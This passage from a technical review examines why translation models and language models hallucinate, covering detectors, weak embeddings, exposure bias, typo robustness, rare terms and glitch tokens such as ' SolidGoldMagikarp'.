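Xu and colleagues also found that the contributions in hallucinations came from fewer source tokens, whereas Tang, Fomicheva and Specia found a wider spread. These results can both be right, because Tang, Fomicheva and Specia measured each output token separately, while Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole translation. In a sound translation, each output word might draw on one source token, and a different one each time, so the contributions are concentrated at each step but evenly spread on average. If a hallucination draws on the same two source tokens throughout, its contributions are more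 spread out at each step but more concentrated on average.

### The detector on natural text

Xu and colleagues used these patterns to build a detector, a network with fewer than 400 parameters. Its inputs are the staticity and the contributions of the first and last few source tokens. They trained it on about 1,000 examples from disturbed sentences and tested it on undisturbed text of a different kind from the translation models' training data. The German–English test set had 423 translations of EU legislation, 189 of them hallucinated, and the English–Chinese set had 408 translations of talks, 111 of them hallucinated. The table gives the AUC.

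| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |
| Same features, from attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| Sentence similarity (LASER) | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| Source contribution patterns | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| The same without staticity | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| The same without first and last tokens | 92.7 | 96.1 |

The detector's F1 scores were 81.2 and 86.4. Staticity is the most important feature, since removing it lowers the scores by 15 to 17 points and removing the others barely changes them. The detector was trained only on disturbed sentences, so hallucinations on disturbed and ordinary text must have something in common inside the model.

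Rare words probably explain why low probability was such a poor sign of hallucination here. Xu and colleagues found that a model can give a low probability to a faithful translation with rare words and a high probability to a hallucination made of frequent words.

The detector can miss a hallucination that arises because the model mistranslates a long stretch of rare or unseen tokens. In one example, the source is a German legal clause in capital letters about goods sent into the Community in the condition in which they went to an exhibition. The output, also mostly in capitals, is about being "considered in the Community" and ends with "you will be exclusive". The German words are ordinary, but a tokenizer trained mostly on their lower-case forms will split them into unusual pieces. The decoder may then move through the source normally but get no usable information from it. If so, hallucinations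 can arise in at least two ways, and staticity reveals only one of them.

Nearly half of the German–English test translations were hallucinations, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran the English–Chinese model on 10,000 news sentences. Of the 20 translations that the detector ranked most suspicious, 45 percent were hallucinations. When combined with LASER at a stricter threshold, the detector flagged nine translations, eight of them correctly. That precision is useful for a warning system, but the number of hallucinations it missed is unknown.

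*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) reports a similar rigidity in the attention weights of the German–English model from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. The average distance that attention moved along the source between one output token and the next was 0.082 in hallucinations and 0.124 in correct translations. In fully detached hallucinations, the same source token received the most attention at practically every step. Oscillatory hallucinations did not show this pattern, so they may well have a different mechanism.

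### Weak embeddings

Everything so far concerns how the decoder uses the source. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, asked whether the source information was available to the decoder.

One study froze an English–German Transformer trained mainly on news, then trained a simple add-on for each layer to predict the German words from that layer's vectors alone. If the add-on does well, the layer holds the information needed for word-by-word translation. The test set contained 7,883 sentences from talks, of which 652 counted as hallucinated because their translations had almost no overlap with the reference.

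| Share of words predicted correctly | All talks | Hallucinated sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 39.0% | 28.6% | 10.4 |
| Sixth (last) encoder layer | 43.4% | 31.5% | 11.9 |

Most of the gap is already present in the embeddings, before the encoder processes them. The result held for English–French and for five other types of text, where the average gap at the embeddings was 15.2 points. We would expect a gap this early if hallucinated sentences contained many poorly learned words, and it is the most direct support for rare tokens as a cause of hallucination.

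But Yan and colleagues did not count how often the words had appeared in training. The way they selected sentences may also have created part of the gap. If a human translator translated a sentence very freely, a good machine translation will overlap little with the reference and will count as a hallucination. The add-on will also fail to predict the translator's unexpected words, however good the embeddings are. Checking the sentences by hand would have removed this problem.

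Weak embeddings don't predict hallucinations well across types of text either. The embeddings did worst on the Koran, with 18.3 percent of words correct, compared with 32.7 percent on software texts. Yet 26 percent of the Koran sentences counted as hallucinated, compared with 43 percent of the software sentences.

The researchers also tested the decoder. It combines self-attention, which covers the words already written, with cross-attention, which covers the encoder's vectors. They removed one or the other from a single layer at a time. These are the results for the fifth of six layers:

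| Fifth decoder layer | All talks | Hallucinated sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.0% | 47.7% | 11.3 |
| Without self-attention | 35.8% | 24.2% | 11.6 |
| Without cross-attention | 23.3% | 21.5% | 1.8 |

The gap almost disappears without cross-attention, so Yan and colleagues conclude that hallucination affects cross-attention most. The result shows that the difference reaches the layer through the source and not through the German words already written, but it can't show where on that path the fault lies. The gap would shrink in the same way whether the attention picked the wrong vectors or picked the right ones but they held too little information.

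They also argue that cross-attention repairs some of the encoder's errors. The first test used cross-attention to align English and German words, and the accuracy gap between the hallucinated sentences and the full set barely grew. Without cross-attention, the gap in single-word BLEU grew from 7.3 points at the embeddings to about 17.4 at the last encoder layer. But both BLEU scores also rose steeply. The hallucinated sentences scored 54 percent as high as the full set at the embeddings (8.6 against 15.9) and 57 percent as high at the last layer (23.1 against 40.5). Their relative score did not fall in the encoder, so there may have been little to repair.

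Another result suggests that missing information does not fully explain hallucinations. Dale and colleagues had the German–English model translate 200 sentences again, ten times each, with parts of the network switched off at random, and kept the version of each with the highest source contribution. More than half of the original translations were hallucinations, and this procedure reduced their number by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Since the model's weights had not changed, it must have already learned enough about the words in most of the sentences that had produced hallucinations to translate them better.

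### Exposure bias

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, attribute hallucination partly to exposure bias, a mismatch between how a decoder is trained and how it is used. During training, the decoder predicts each word from the correct words before it, but in use it predicts from its own output, which may be wrong. Because it hasn't learned to discount wrong words, it may continue an early mistake instead of returning to the source.

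Researchers trained a German–English model on medical texts and tested it on law, software, the Koran and subtitles. It translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a Koran verse against listening to "Ableugner" (deniers) as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning from a medicine leaflet. About a third of its translations of non-medical texts were hallucinations, compared with 1 to 2 percent for medical texts.

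Wang and Sennrich then compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to random sentences from the medical test set. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the next word of a random sentence was about as probable as the next word of the correct translation, so a decoder that starts wrongly is barely penalized for continuing.

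This can even make the hallucination the most probable translation overall. Suppose each of the ten tokens in a correct translation has a probability of 0.4, while a stock phrase starts with a token of probability 0.05 and continues with nine of probability 0.6:

$$0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001 \qquad\qquad 0.05 \times 0.6^{9} \approx 0.0005$$

Greedy decoding discards the stock phrase at the first token. A wide beam search keeps it long enough for it to win.

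To test whether exposure bias was responsible, Wang and Sennrich trained the models further with minimum risk training. The model generates several complete translations of each training sentence, and training makes those that resemble the reference more probable. The model therefore learns from its own output, including its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations on unfamiliar texts. Label smoothing is a common training setting that discourages extreme probabilities.

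| Training | Greedy | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no label smoothing | 28 | 35 | 37 |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| Standard, with label smoothing | 27 | 33 | 39 |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24 | 26 | 32 |

Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations in every reported comparison, and wider beams increased them, as the account predicts. For "Ableugner" the retrained model wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", a bad translation that still attempts the right word. Voita and colleagues later found that this kind of training also raised the source contribution and that the retrained model was the least affected by unrelated beginnings.

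The effect is moderate, though, since roughly four fifths of the hallucinations remained with a beam of 4. Either minimum risk training removed exposure bias only partly, or most of these hallucinations have another cause. Wider beams don't always do harm, since beam search made Agarwal and colleagues' system more robust to inserted tokens.

Exposure bias also can't explain why the same model hallucinated so much less on medical texts, since the model was just as unused to its own mistakes there. Something about the unfamiliar input has to cause the first wrong word, and poorly learned tokens are an obvious candidate.

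Some researchers doubt that early errors matter so much. According to Wang and Sennrich, *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) argues that their role is overstated and that features of the language explain part of the loss of accuracy late in a sentence. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that language models can recover from artificial errors in the text they continue. This second objection carries less weight for translation, because a language model without a source has recovered once its text is sensible again, while a sensible translation can still have nothing to do with the source.

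### Why an early disturbance might do more harm

Exposure bias may explain why UNK did the most damage near the beginning of a Romanian sentence. In languages with similar word order, the first source words mostly determine the first output words. These are the words for which Wang and Sennrich's model could distinguish a correct translation from a random one. If an unfamiliar token makes them wrong, the decoder continues from those errors. If the token comes late, the decoder has already produced most of a correct translation, which keeps the rest on topic.

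Other explanations are possible. Voita and colleagues found that early source tokens contribute more to the whole translation than later ones, except for the last three. Damage to an early token may therefore affect more words. In the hallucinations that Xu and colleagues studied, the contributions came disproportionately from the beginning of the source, even when the misspellings were scattered at random.

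Exposure bias does not easily explain the timing that Onyshchuk and colleagues found. In correct translations, attention moves around the source for roughly the first quarter of the output and then settles. In hallucinations, this phase is already missing at the first step, when the decoder has not yet written anything that could mislead it. The curves average many translations by relative position, so their first point may cover several tokens in a long sentence. Still, they suggest that many hallucinations begin with the way the model processes the source. Total source contribution can't be used to check this, because it is 1 by definition for the first token.

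None of these researchers tested the explanation directly. One could do so by inserting the same token at different places in a sentence, replacing the first wrong output word with the correct one, and letting the model continue. If the translation recovers, the decoder's own mistake was keeping the hallucination going. If it fails again, the problem is in the encoder or the attention. Comparing early and late insertions would then show whether exposure bias explains the effect of position.

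### Which explanations are compatible

| Suspected fault | Main evidence | Did anyone change the suspected cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings hold too little information | Yan and colleagues: the gap is present before the encoder | No |
| The decoder relies too little on the source | Dale and colleagues: AUC of 98.7 for fully detached hallucinations | Indirectly, through minimum risk training |
| The decoder keeps drawing on the same source tokens | Xu and colleagues: AUC of 91.4 and 96.5 on natural text | No |
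| The decoder trusts its own early mistakes | Wang and Sennrich: random continuations are almost as probable as correct ones | Yes, and hallucinations fell by about a fifth |

Weak embeddings can explain how a hallucination starts, and exposure bias can explain why it continues. A poorly learned word makes the decoder's first predictions uncertain, so it begins with a common phrase from its training data, and each further word makes it more likely to continue that phrase. But a hallucination can also start without a weak embedding, since common words can trigger one when they disturb a memorized sentence. Exposure bias is also compatible with low source contribution, because a decoder that relies more on its own previous words necessarily relies less on the source. The conflict is over whether the total source contribution falls at all when a disturbed input causes the hallucination.

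The high detection scores in the table don't show which of these explanations is right, because a signal can detect hallucinations without causing them. LaBSE recognizes fully detached hallucinations about as well as source contribution does, and it uses only the two sentences, not the translation model's internals. A fixed pattern of contributions could also be a consequence of hallucination, since a decoder that is already producing a stock phrase can continue without moving through the source. Experiments that change the suspected cause are better evidence, but there are few of them: minimum risk training, and the attribution penalty for the Romanian–English model, whose control had probably deteriorated.

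## Disturbed source text in large multilingual models and language models used as translators

Most of the models described so far were small and translated between two languages. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested whether altered sentences also disturb much larger models. The largest translation model they tested has 12 billion parameters, almost 300 times as many as the model of Raunak and colleagues.

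### Altered sentences in 31 languages

M2M-100 is a family of translation models for 100 languages, trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs. Its three versions have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters. A fourth model, SMaLL100, has 330 million and learned from the largest version, with the same amount of data for every translation direction. The researchers also prompted ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to translate. The test had four steps:

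1. Every model translates about 2,000 English sentences from Wikipedia into 31 languages.
2. For each language, the researchers discard sentences for which any model scores 9 or less on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that treats languages more evenly. They keep the fifth with the best average scores.
3. They alter these sentences as Xu and colleagues did, with misspellings, changed capitals or a frequent token at the beginning.
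4. If the new translation scores below 3, they count a hallucination.

In a check by hand, over 85 percent of the translations flagged in this way contained material unrelated to the source.

The published rates are consistent with a test of about 1,200 altered sentences per language, so the table also gives the number of hallucinations each rate implies. "Low-resource" languages are those with little training data.

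| Model | 7 low-resource languages | 19 mid-resource languages | 5 high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% (18) | 0.009% (2) | 0.017% (1) |
| M2M, 418 million | 0.261% (22) | 0.140% (32) | 0 |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% (7) | 0.035% (8) | 0 |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% (25) | 0.017% (4) | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% (5) | 0.183% (42) | 0 |

The M2M models each produced no hallucinations in about 6,000 attempts at translating into high-resource languages. At 0.11 percent, the minimum rate estimated above for the 2018 system, each would have produced six or seven. The comparison is rough because the thresholds differ and this test used only sentences that every model had translated acceptably.

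Larger models were not reliably better with low-resource languages, where the largest M2M model did worst. It hallucinated much more often than the smallest when translating into Asturian, although both had trained on the same data.

The researchers also report that the quality of the original translation hardly predicted whether a sentence would fail, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.01. But hallucinations were so rare that the correlation could not have been large. If one sentence in a thousand fails and quality scores are normally distributed, the strongest possible correlation is about −0.1.

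### Answering instead of translating

ChatGPT's failures differed from those of the translation models, and none was oscillatory. It often wrote in the wrong language, added text of its own or failed to translate at all. In one case its output stated that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated into Vietnamese. In the published version of the study, Guerreiro and colleagues added GPT-4, which had fewer hallucinations in low-resource languages.

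It is unclear how many of ChatGPT's failures the alterations caused. The translation models used beam search, which gives the same output every time, while ChatGPT ran on default settings that choose words partly at random. Almost all of ChatGPT's hallucinations disappeared when the researchers sampled again, so some might also have occurred on the unaltered sentence. Translating that sentence several times would have shown how often.

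Later work suggests that language models sometimes fail to start translating. In examples from *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model, replied to the source text, continued it or elaborated on its topic. When the researchers amplified a single internal feature, the model translated the text, so it could process the words well enough to do so. The examples were selected, so they don't show how common the fault is.

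The wording of the prompt also matters. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) compared three prompts by the share of outputs that were in the right language and had no added explanations. A prompt that told the model to output only the translation produced the highest share. Rare source words alone can't explain failures that depend on the instruction.

Other language models do produce oscillatory hallucinations, and *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) found a substantial number of them. It also compared which English sentences triggered hallucinations of any kind in different target languages. Translation into Chinese triggered hallucinations for 2,178 sentences, but only 5 to 19 of these also did so in any one other language. Czech had only 202 such sentences, which limited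 its possible overlap with Chinese, but at most 17 of the 202 also triggered hallucinations in any one other language. If unfamiliar source words were enough to cause a hallucination, the same sentences should have failed much more consistently across languages.

Repetition is easy to detect, but *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) points out that unrelated material in a language model's translation may cover only part of the output, which makes it harder to find.

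### Hallucinations on unaltered text

Deliberately altering the source text makes hallucinations frequent enough to study, but the results may not carry over to ordinary text. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues picked 3,415 suspicious translations from 1.3 million translations of clean sentences that the model had not seen in training. Of these 3,415, 60 percent were correct and 294 were hallucinations (323 by Dale and colleagues' count). That is about one hallucination per 4,400 translations, but the true rate is higher because nobody checked the rest of the 1.3 million.

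Detection methods developed on altered or unfamiliar text worked badly here. One common test, which looks for translations with almost no overlap with the reference, flagged only two of the 1.3 million. Natural hallucinations often keep something from the source. For example, a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a statement that a hotel was in the centre of Stockholm, near the train station. Heavy attention to the end of the source sentence, another supposed warning sign, mostly picked out correct translations. This weakens the attention evidence from Raunak and colleagues, who had found more attention on the last source token in memorized sentences.

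None of the German words in the Stockholm sentence is rare. Another source sentence contains the rare word "Aporie", a philosophical term for an insoluble contradiction. The model defined it as "the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia". Two examples can't show whether rare words are more common in hallucinated sentences, and the researchers did not count the rare words.

In the multilingual study, Guerreiro and colleagues also looked for hallucinations on unaltered sentences, in 64 translation directions to and from English. They flagged translations that repeated phrases or to which the source sentence contributed very little. They left out the GPT models because measuring the source's contribution requires access to a model's internals.

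| Model | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource | All, into English | All, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 2.4% | 0.055% | 0.005% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| M2M, 418 million | 15.2% | 0.254% | 0.025% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.110% | 0.010% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.034% | 0 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

A few translation directions with very high hallucination rates dominate the low-resource averages. For the M2M models, the median direction had a rate between 1.4 and 2.9 percent. Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination* lists English to Pashto, English to Welsh, and Welsh to English among the directions above 10 percent.

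The researchers conclude that larger models of the same family hallucinate less. This is true for each resource level, but not for both translation directions. From the smallest to the largest M2M model, the average hallucination rate fell by about half when translating out of English but rose from 1.8 to 2.5 percent when translating into it.

SMaLL100, the smallest model, did much better than the others on low-resource languages. Its decoder has three layers instead of twelve, and the researchers suspect that this makes it rely more on the encoder. Its higher source contribution supports this explanation. However, it also trained on a more even mix of languages, so the decoder may not be the reason.

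Low-resource languages surely have more poorly learned tokens, but this can't be the only cause of their hallucinations, because their training data is also noisier. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and some toxic hallucinations exactly matched sentences in the training data. Unfamiliar vocabulary also had less effect than one might expect, as hallucination rates were not consistently higher on medical texts about COVID-19 than on Wikipedia sentences. For the smallest M2M model and low-resource languages, the rate was 6.3 percent on medical texts and 7.8 percent on Wikipedia. Wang and Sennrich's medical model hallucinated far more often on unfamiliar subjects, but M2M's web data covers many subjects, so medical vocabulary was probably less new to it.

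### Misspelled words

Misspellings break common words into unusual pieces, so they are a practical way to test how a model handles unfamiliar input. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) damaged between 10 and 100 percent of the words in Wikipedia-style test sentences. They measured quality with COMET, a program trained on human ratings to score translations, and fitted a straight line to the decline. The last three columns show how many COMET points a model would lose if every word were damaged. All figures are for English to French.

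| Model | COMET, clean text | Two letters swapped | A letter missing | A letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (233 million parameters) | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion) | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 |
| Tower (7 billion) | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 |

OPUS is a conventional model for one language pair, NLLB is a multilingual translation model, and Tower is a language model adapted for translation. Their scores differ by about one point on clean text and by more than 60 points on text with swapped letters.

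Size doesn't explain the difference in robustness, since M2M with 1.2 billion parameters was nearly as fragile as OPUS, while an NLLB model of about the same size was almost as robust as the larger NLLB. Multilingual training doesn't explain it either, because both M2M and NLLB are multilingual. The tokenizer is not the main reason for GPT-3.5's robustness. Replacing a letter in each English word with one from a neighbouring key raised the number of pieces per word from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5 and from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS. GPT-3.5 therefore also received many unusual pieces, but must have learned to interpret them. Peters and Martins leave open what kind of training produces this ability.

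The advantage also holds for real errors. The models translated social media posts, in which 7 to 9 percent of the words were nonstandard, and corrected versions of the same posts. From English to German, the errors lowered OPUS's result on a related quality score by 6.5 points and GPT-3.5's by only 1.2.

These are average scores, so they don't show how often a model hallucinated. When the researchers swapped letters in French text, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept writing fluent English even as the damage increased, so a reader would have had little warning of errors.

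Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, found that newer open models remain sensitive to typing errors. They tested 18 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on translation and other tasks, using errors based on each language's keyboard layout. When 10 percent of the words contained errors, the average score fell by 9.9 percent for the smallest Gemma model and by 3.7 percent for the largest, but by 5.7 percent for both the smallest and largest Qwen models.

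The Gemma models handled source errors better when translating from English than into English, whereas the M2M models hallucinated more when translating from English. Both results make sense if typing errors mainly affect how well a model reads the source, while natural hallucinations depend more on how well it writes the target language.

Familiar errors may do less harm than unfamiliar ones. With errors in 70 percent of the words, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 29.7 on translation when the errors imitated keyboard typos and 24.2 when they were random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had seen similar typos in training. But changes taken from Wikipedia's edit history lowered the score further, to 22.5. Some of those edits replace a word with one that means something different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

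### Rare terms in recent language models

The clearest evidence on rare words in recent systems comes from ancient Greek medicine. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages by the physician Galen. Ten came from a theoretical work with two published English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists marked the errors in all 60 translations without knowing which model had written them, and calculated a score:

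$$100 - 100\cdot\frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 25\,n_{\text{critical}}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The theoretical work averaged 95.2 and the recipe book 79.9. Two recipe passages account for most of the gap, and without them the recipe book averaged 91.4. On one of these passages, GPT-5 scored 0, Claude 21.8 and Gemini 65.8. In the two passages, 41 and 43 percent of the distinct words were rare, occurring fewer than 50 times, if at all, in a 10-million-word collection of Greek. No other passage exceeded 24 percent.

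Across the ten recipe passages, the share of rare words correlated at −0.97 with the score. This figure depends heavily on the two extreme passages, and without them it is −0.71, which could be due to chance with only eight passages. The two passages are also dense with ingredients, and scholars still dispute the meaning of some of the terms. But the models also mistranslated rare terms that have clear English equivalents, so disputed meanings are not the whole explanation.

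A few wrong words can reduce a translation's score to 0, so a 0 alone does not show that the model hallucinated. GPT-5's translation had 13 critical errors. If it was 300 words long, these alone would deduct 13 × 25 / 300 × 100 ≈ 108 points. Of the 57 critical errors in the recipe book, 20 concerned minerals and 15 plants. According to Zainaldin and colleagues, the translations usually preserved the general sense and the argument even where individual terms were wrong. They did not count hallucinations separately because they saw no practical way to distinguish them from other misreadings.

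This failure differs from the Romanian–English model's translations about EU directives, but it can be just as dangerous in a recipe for a drug. It may also have little effect on automatic scores. GPT-5's failed translation scored 73.3 on COMET, only a few points below its average for the recipe book, so GPT-3.5 could have made serious errors in single words despite the small losses that Peters and Martins measured. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well translate more of the terms correctly.

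Two other studies also found that rare words make errors more likely, though neither found widespread damage to the sentence. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) examined translations by DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It found a correlation of 0.41 between how unusual a passage was and how badly a language model rated its translation, which accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the ratings. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) reports that less popular names were translated worse from English to Korean but had no significant effect on the rest of the sentence.

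Supplying the missing knowledge is a more direct test than a correlation. *SLoW* (2025) describes a method that adds dictionary entries for the lowest-frequency words to the prompt. The method improved translation and compared well with other ways of choosing entries, as we would expect if the models lacked knowledge of those words in particular.

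## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries that language models never learned

In early 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" and reliably wrote "distribute" instead. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* how they found the string by accident. They had clustered the token embeddings of two open language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few odd strings, such as " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept turning up where they expected a typical member of the cluster. The space at the start of some of these strings is part of the token, because GPT tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it.

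ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". With most of the strange tokens, it stopped after the opening quotation mark. The older GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta was more erratic. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." and sometimes wrote that it could not hear, spelled out unrelated letters or named a different strange token.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested the entire vocabulary of 50,257 entries:

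1. They asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token and set aside the few thousand that it did not clearly repeat.
2. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked for an exact copy of each list, which left 374.
3. They sorted the 374 into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" tokens.

A typical token in the larger group is "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". It could write the fragment inside the word but tended not to write it alone. The truly weird tokens make up 0.26 percent of the vocabulary.

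The GPT-3 model also gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so rounding errors decided between them. A reader pointed out in a comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that OpenAI's models also gave inconsistent answers to ordinary prompts, since the probabilities could vary by about 1 percent between runs. The inconsistency therefore results from nearly equal probabilities and is not a separate fault of these tokens.

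### How usernames got into the vocabulary

SolidGoldMagikarp is a user of r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one number per comment. Watkins and Rumbelow (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced several other tokens to names on the forum's leaderboard. One is " davidjl", short for davidjl123. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that this user has 163,477 posts there.

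Most of the other strings also come from text that few people would read. Ten occur in files from Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game, and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the code behind an online shop. Three more are parts of the Japanese for "thirty-one". They apparently come from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, which once had a dungeon themed on the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins and its 31 flavours.

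Because BPE chooses its merges by frequency alone, a developer can end up with a useless token in this way:

1. The developer runs BPE on a large collection of web text, in which a username occurs many thousands of times. The username becomes a single token.
2. The developer fixes the vocabulary.
3. The developer trains the model on a different collection, or on a more strictly filtered version of the first one. Comments that contain only a number, log files and shop code are obvious things to leave out.
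4. The model has an embedding for the username but seldom or never updates it.

For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the third step is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins offer it only as a possible, partial explanation. It may not cover every case. Two of the tokens are the online names of Bitcoin developers, and nobody knows why those names became tokens.

A token can also go untrained without any filtering. To build " SolidGoldMagikarp", BPE first had to build "GoldMagikarp", which is also in the vocabulary. The tokenizer then uses the longer token wherever the full name appears, so the shorter one appears only in the rare text where "GoldMagikarp" follows something else. The same thing happened to "lo" in the toy example with "low" and "lowest", except that "GoldMagikarp" has a vocabulary entry, which the model has hardly learned.

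The tokens' positions in the vocabulary support this account, because BPE numbers its merges in order of frequency. "reportprint", "embedreportprint" and "cloneembedreportprint" are numbers 30,897 to 30,899, and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" is number 30,906. These four strings must have been almost equally frequent, so the shorter ones rarely occurred outside the longest one.

*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* treats such leftovers as a separate class. It found sources for almost all the tokens on the list in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data, and disputes that exclusion from training explains most of them. If the strings were in the training text, leftover pieces would be the better explanation for many tokens. But they can't explain " SolidGoldMagikarp", because it is the longest member of its family. Either the name was much rarer in the model's training text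 than in the tokenizer's, or there was some other cause.

### How little the models had learned

GPT-J provides a way to check, because its embeddings are public and it reuses GPT-2's vocabulary. The vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 byte values. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, never uses 13 of these values, so their tokens cannot occur in valid text. Rumbelow and Watkins list the 50 tokens closest to the average of all GPT-J embeddings, and all 13 are among them, at distances between 0.0626 and 0.0640. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is at 0.0628, while the average distance for the whole vocabulary is 1.003.

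By this measure, GPT-J had learned no more about the username than about bytes it could not have encountered. Some other strange tokens, such as " davidjl" at 0.068 and "reportprint" at 0.145, had moved a little further out, as we would expect after a few updates. GPT-3 was trained on different text, and we cannot run the same check on it because its embeddings are not public.

Closeness to the average embedding is not a reliable sign of a glitch token in every model. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that in the largest GPT-2 model, the strange tokens are among those furthest from the average. It suggests that their embeddings stay close to their random starting values, which differ between models. GPT-2 also ties its input and output embeddings, so training moves the embeddings even of tokens absent from the training data.

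The same follow-up compares how well three models copied different kinds of strings. Each prompt showed three strings with their copies and then a fourth to copy.

| Model | 85 strange tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2, largest | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The last column suggests that the models fail on these usernames because each is a single token with little training, rather than because the strings are rare. A random string of letters and digits is rarer than any of the usernames, and the models had almost certainly never seen most of the nonsense strings. Yet they copied nearly all of them, because the tokenizer splits such strings into short, familiar pieces.

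Even so, the largest GPT-2 model copied half of the strange tokens. Copying only requires the model to distinguish a token from the rest of the vocabulary, and an embedding near its random starting value may be distinctive enough for that. Copying a string is also weak evidence that the model knows what the string means.

ChatGPT sometimes responds as though the token were missing. One reader asked what "龍喚士" ("dragon caller") was, and ChatGPT replied that the question lacked information. When the reader asked it to repeat the question, it wrote "What is?"

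Models evidently learned something about other tokens. Willison reports that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", which share some letters with the name. Another reader suggested that ChatGPT mistook r/counting usernames for numbers because they appeared among numbers in the Reddit data, which would explain "182". A model can't learn such associations for a token it has never seen. "Never learned" is therefore accurate for only some of these tokens, and models learned the others badly from a little text.

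When a user asks a model only to repeat an untrained token, the whole answer almost inevitably fails, because the prompt contains nothing else to base a correct answer on. The insults and evasions that result can't show whether an untrained token would also spoil the rest of a longer text.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the embeddings

Land and Bartolo search a model's embeddings for entries that resemble those of tokens known to be unused, because prompting the model with every token is slow and a strange answer can have many causes. Their reference set $O$ of unused tokens can include the 13 impossible bytes, or the dummy entries that developers add to bring the vocabulary up to a convenient size, of which GPT-J has 143.

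For each token $i$, they take the output embedding $u_i$, remove a component that all the embeddings share, and call the result $u'_i$. They then measure its cosine distance from the average of the reference set:

$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j \in O} u'_j \qquad\qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{u'_i \cdot \bar{u}}{\|u'_i\|\,\|\bar{u}\|}$$

A distance near 0 means the embedding points in nearly the same direction as the average embedding of the unused tokens. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and this average was (−1, 0). A token at (−0.9, 0.1) would have a distance of 0.006 and be highly suspicious. A token at (0.2, 0.6) would have a distance of 1.32.

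The method works because training pushes the output embeddings of all absent tokens in almost the same way, so they end up pointing in the same direction. If a token does occur in the training data, training also pulls its embedding towards the contexts where it appears, which gives it a direction of its own.

If a model has separate input embeddings and was trained with weight decay, the length of those embeddings can be a simpler indicator.

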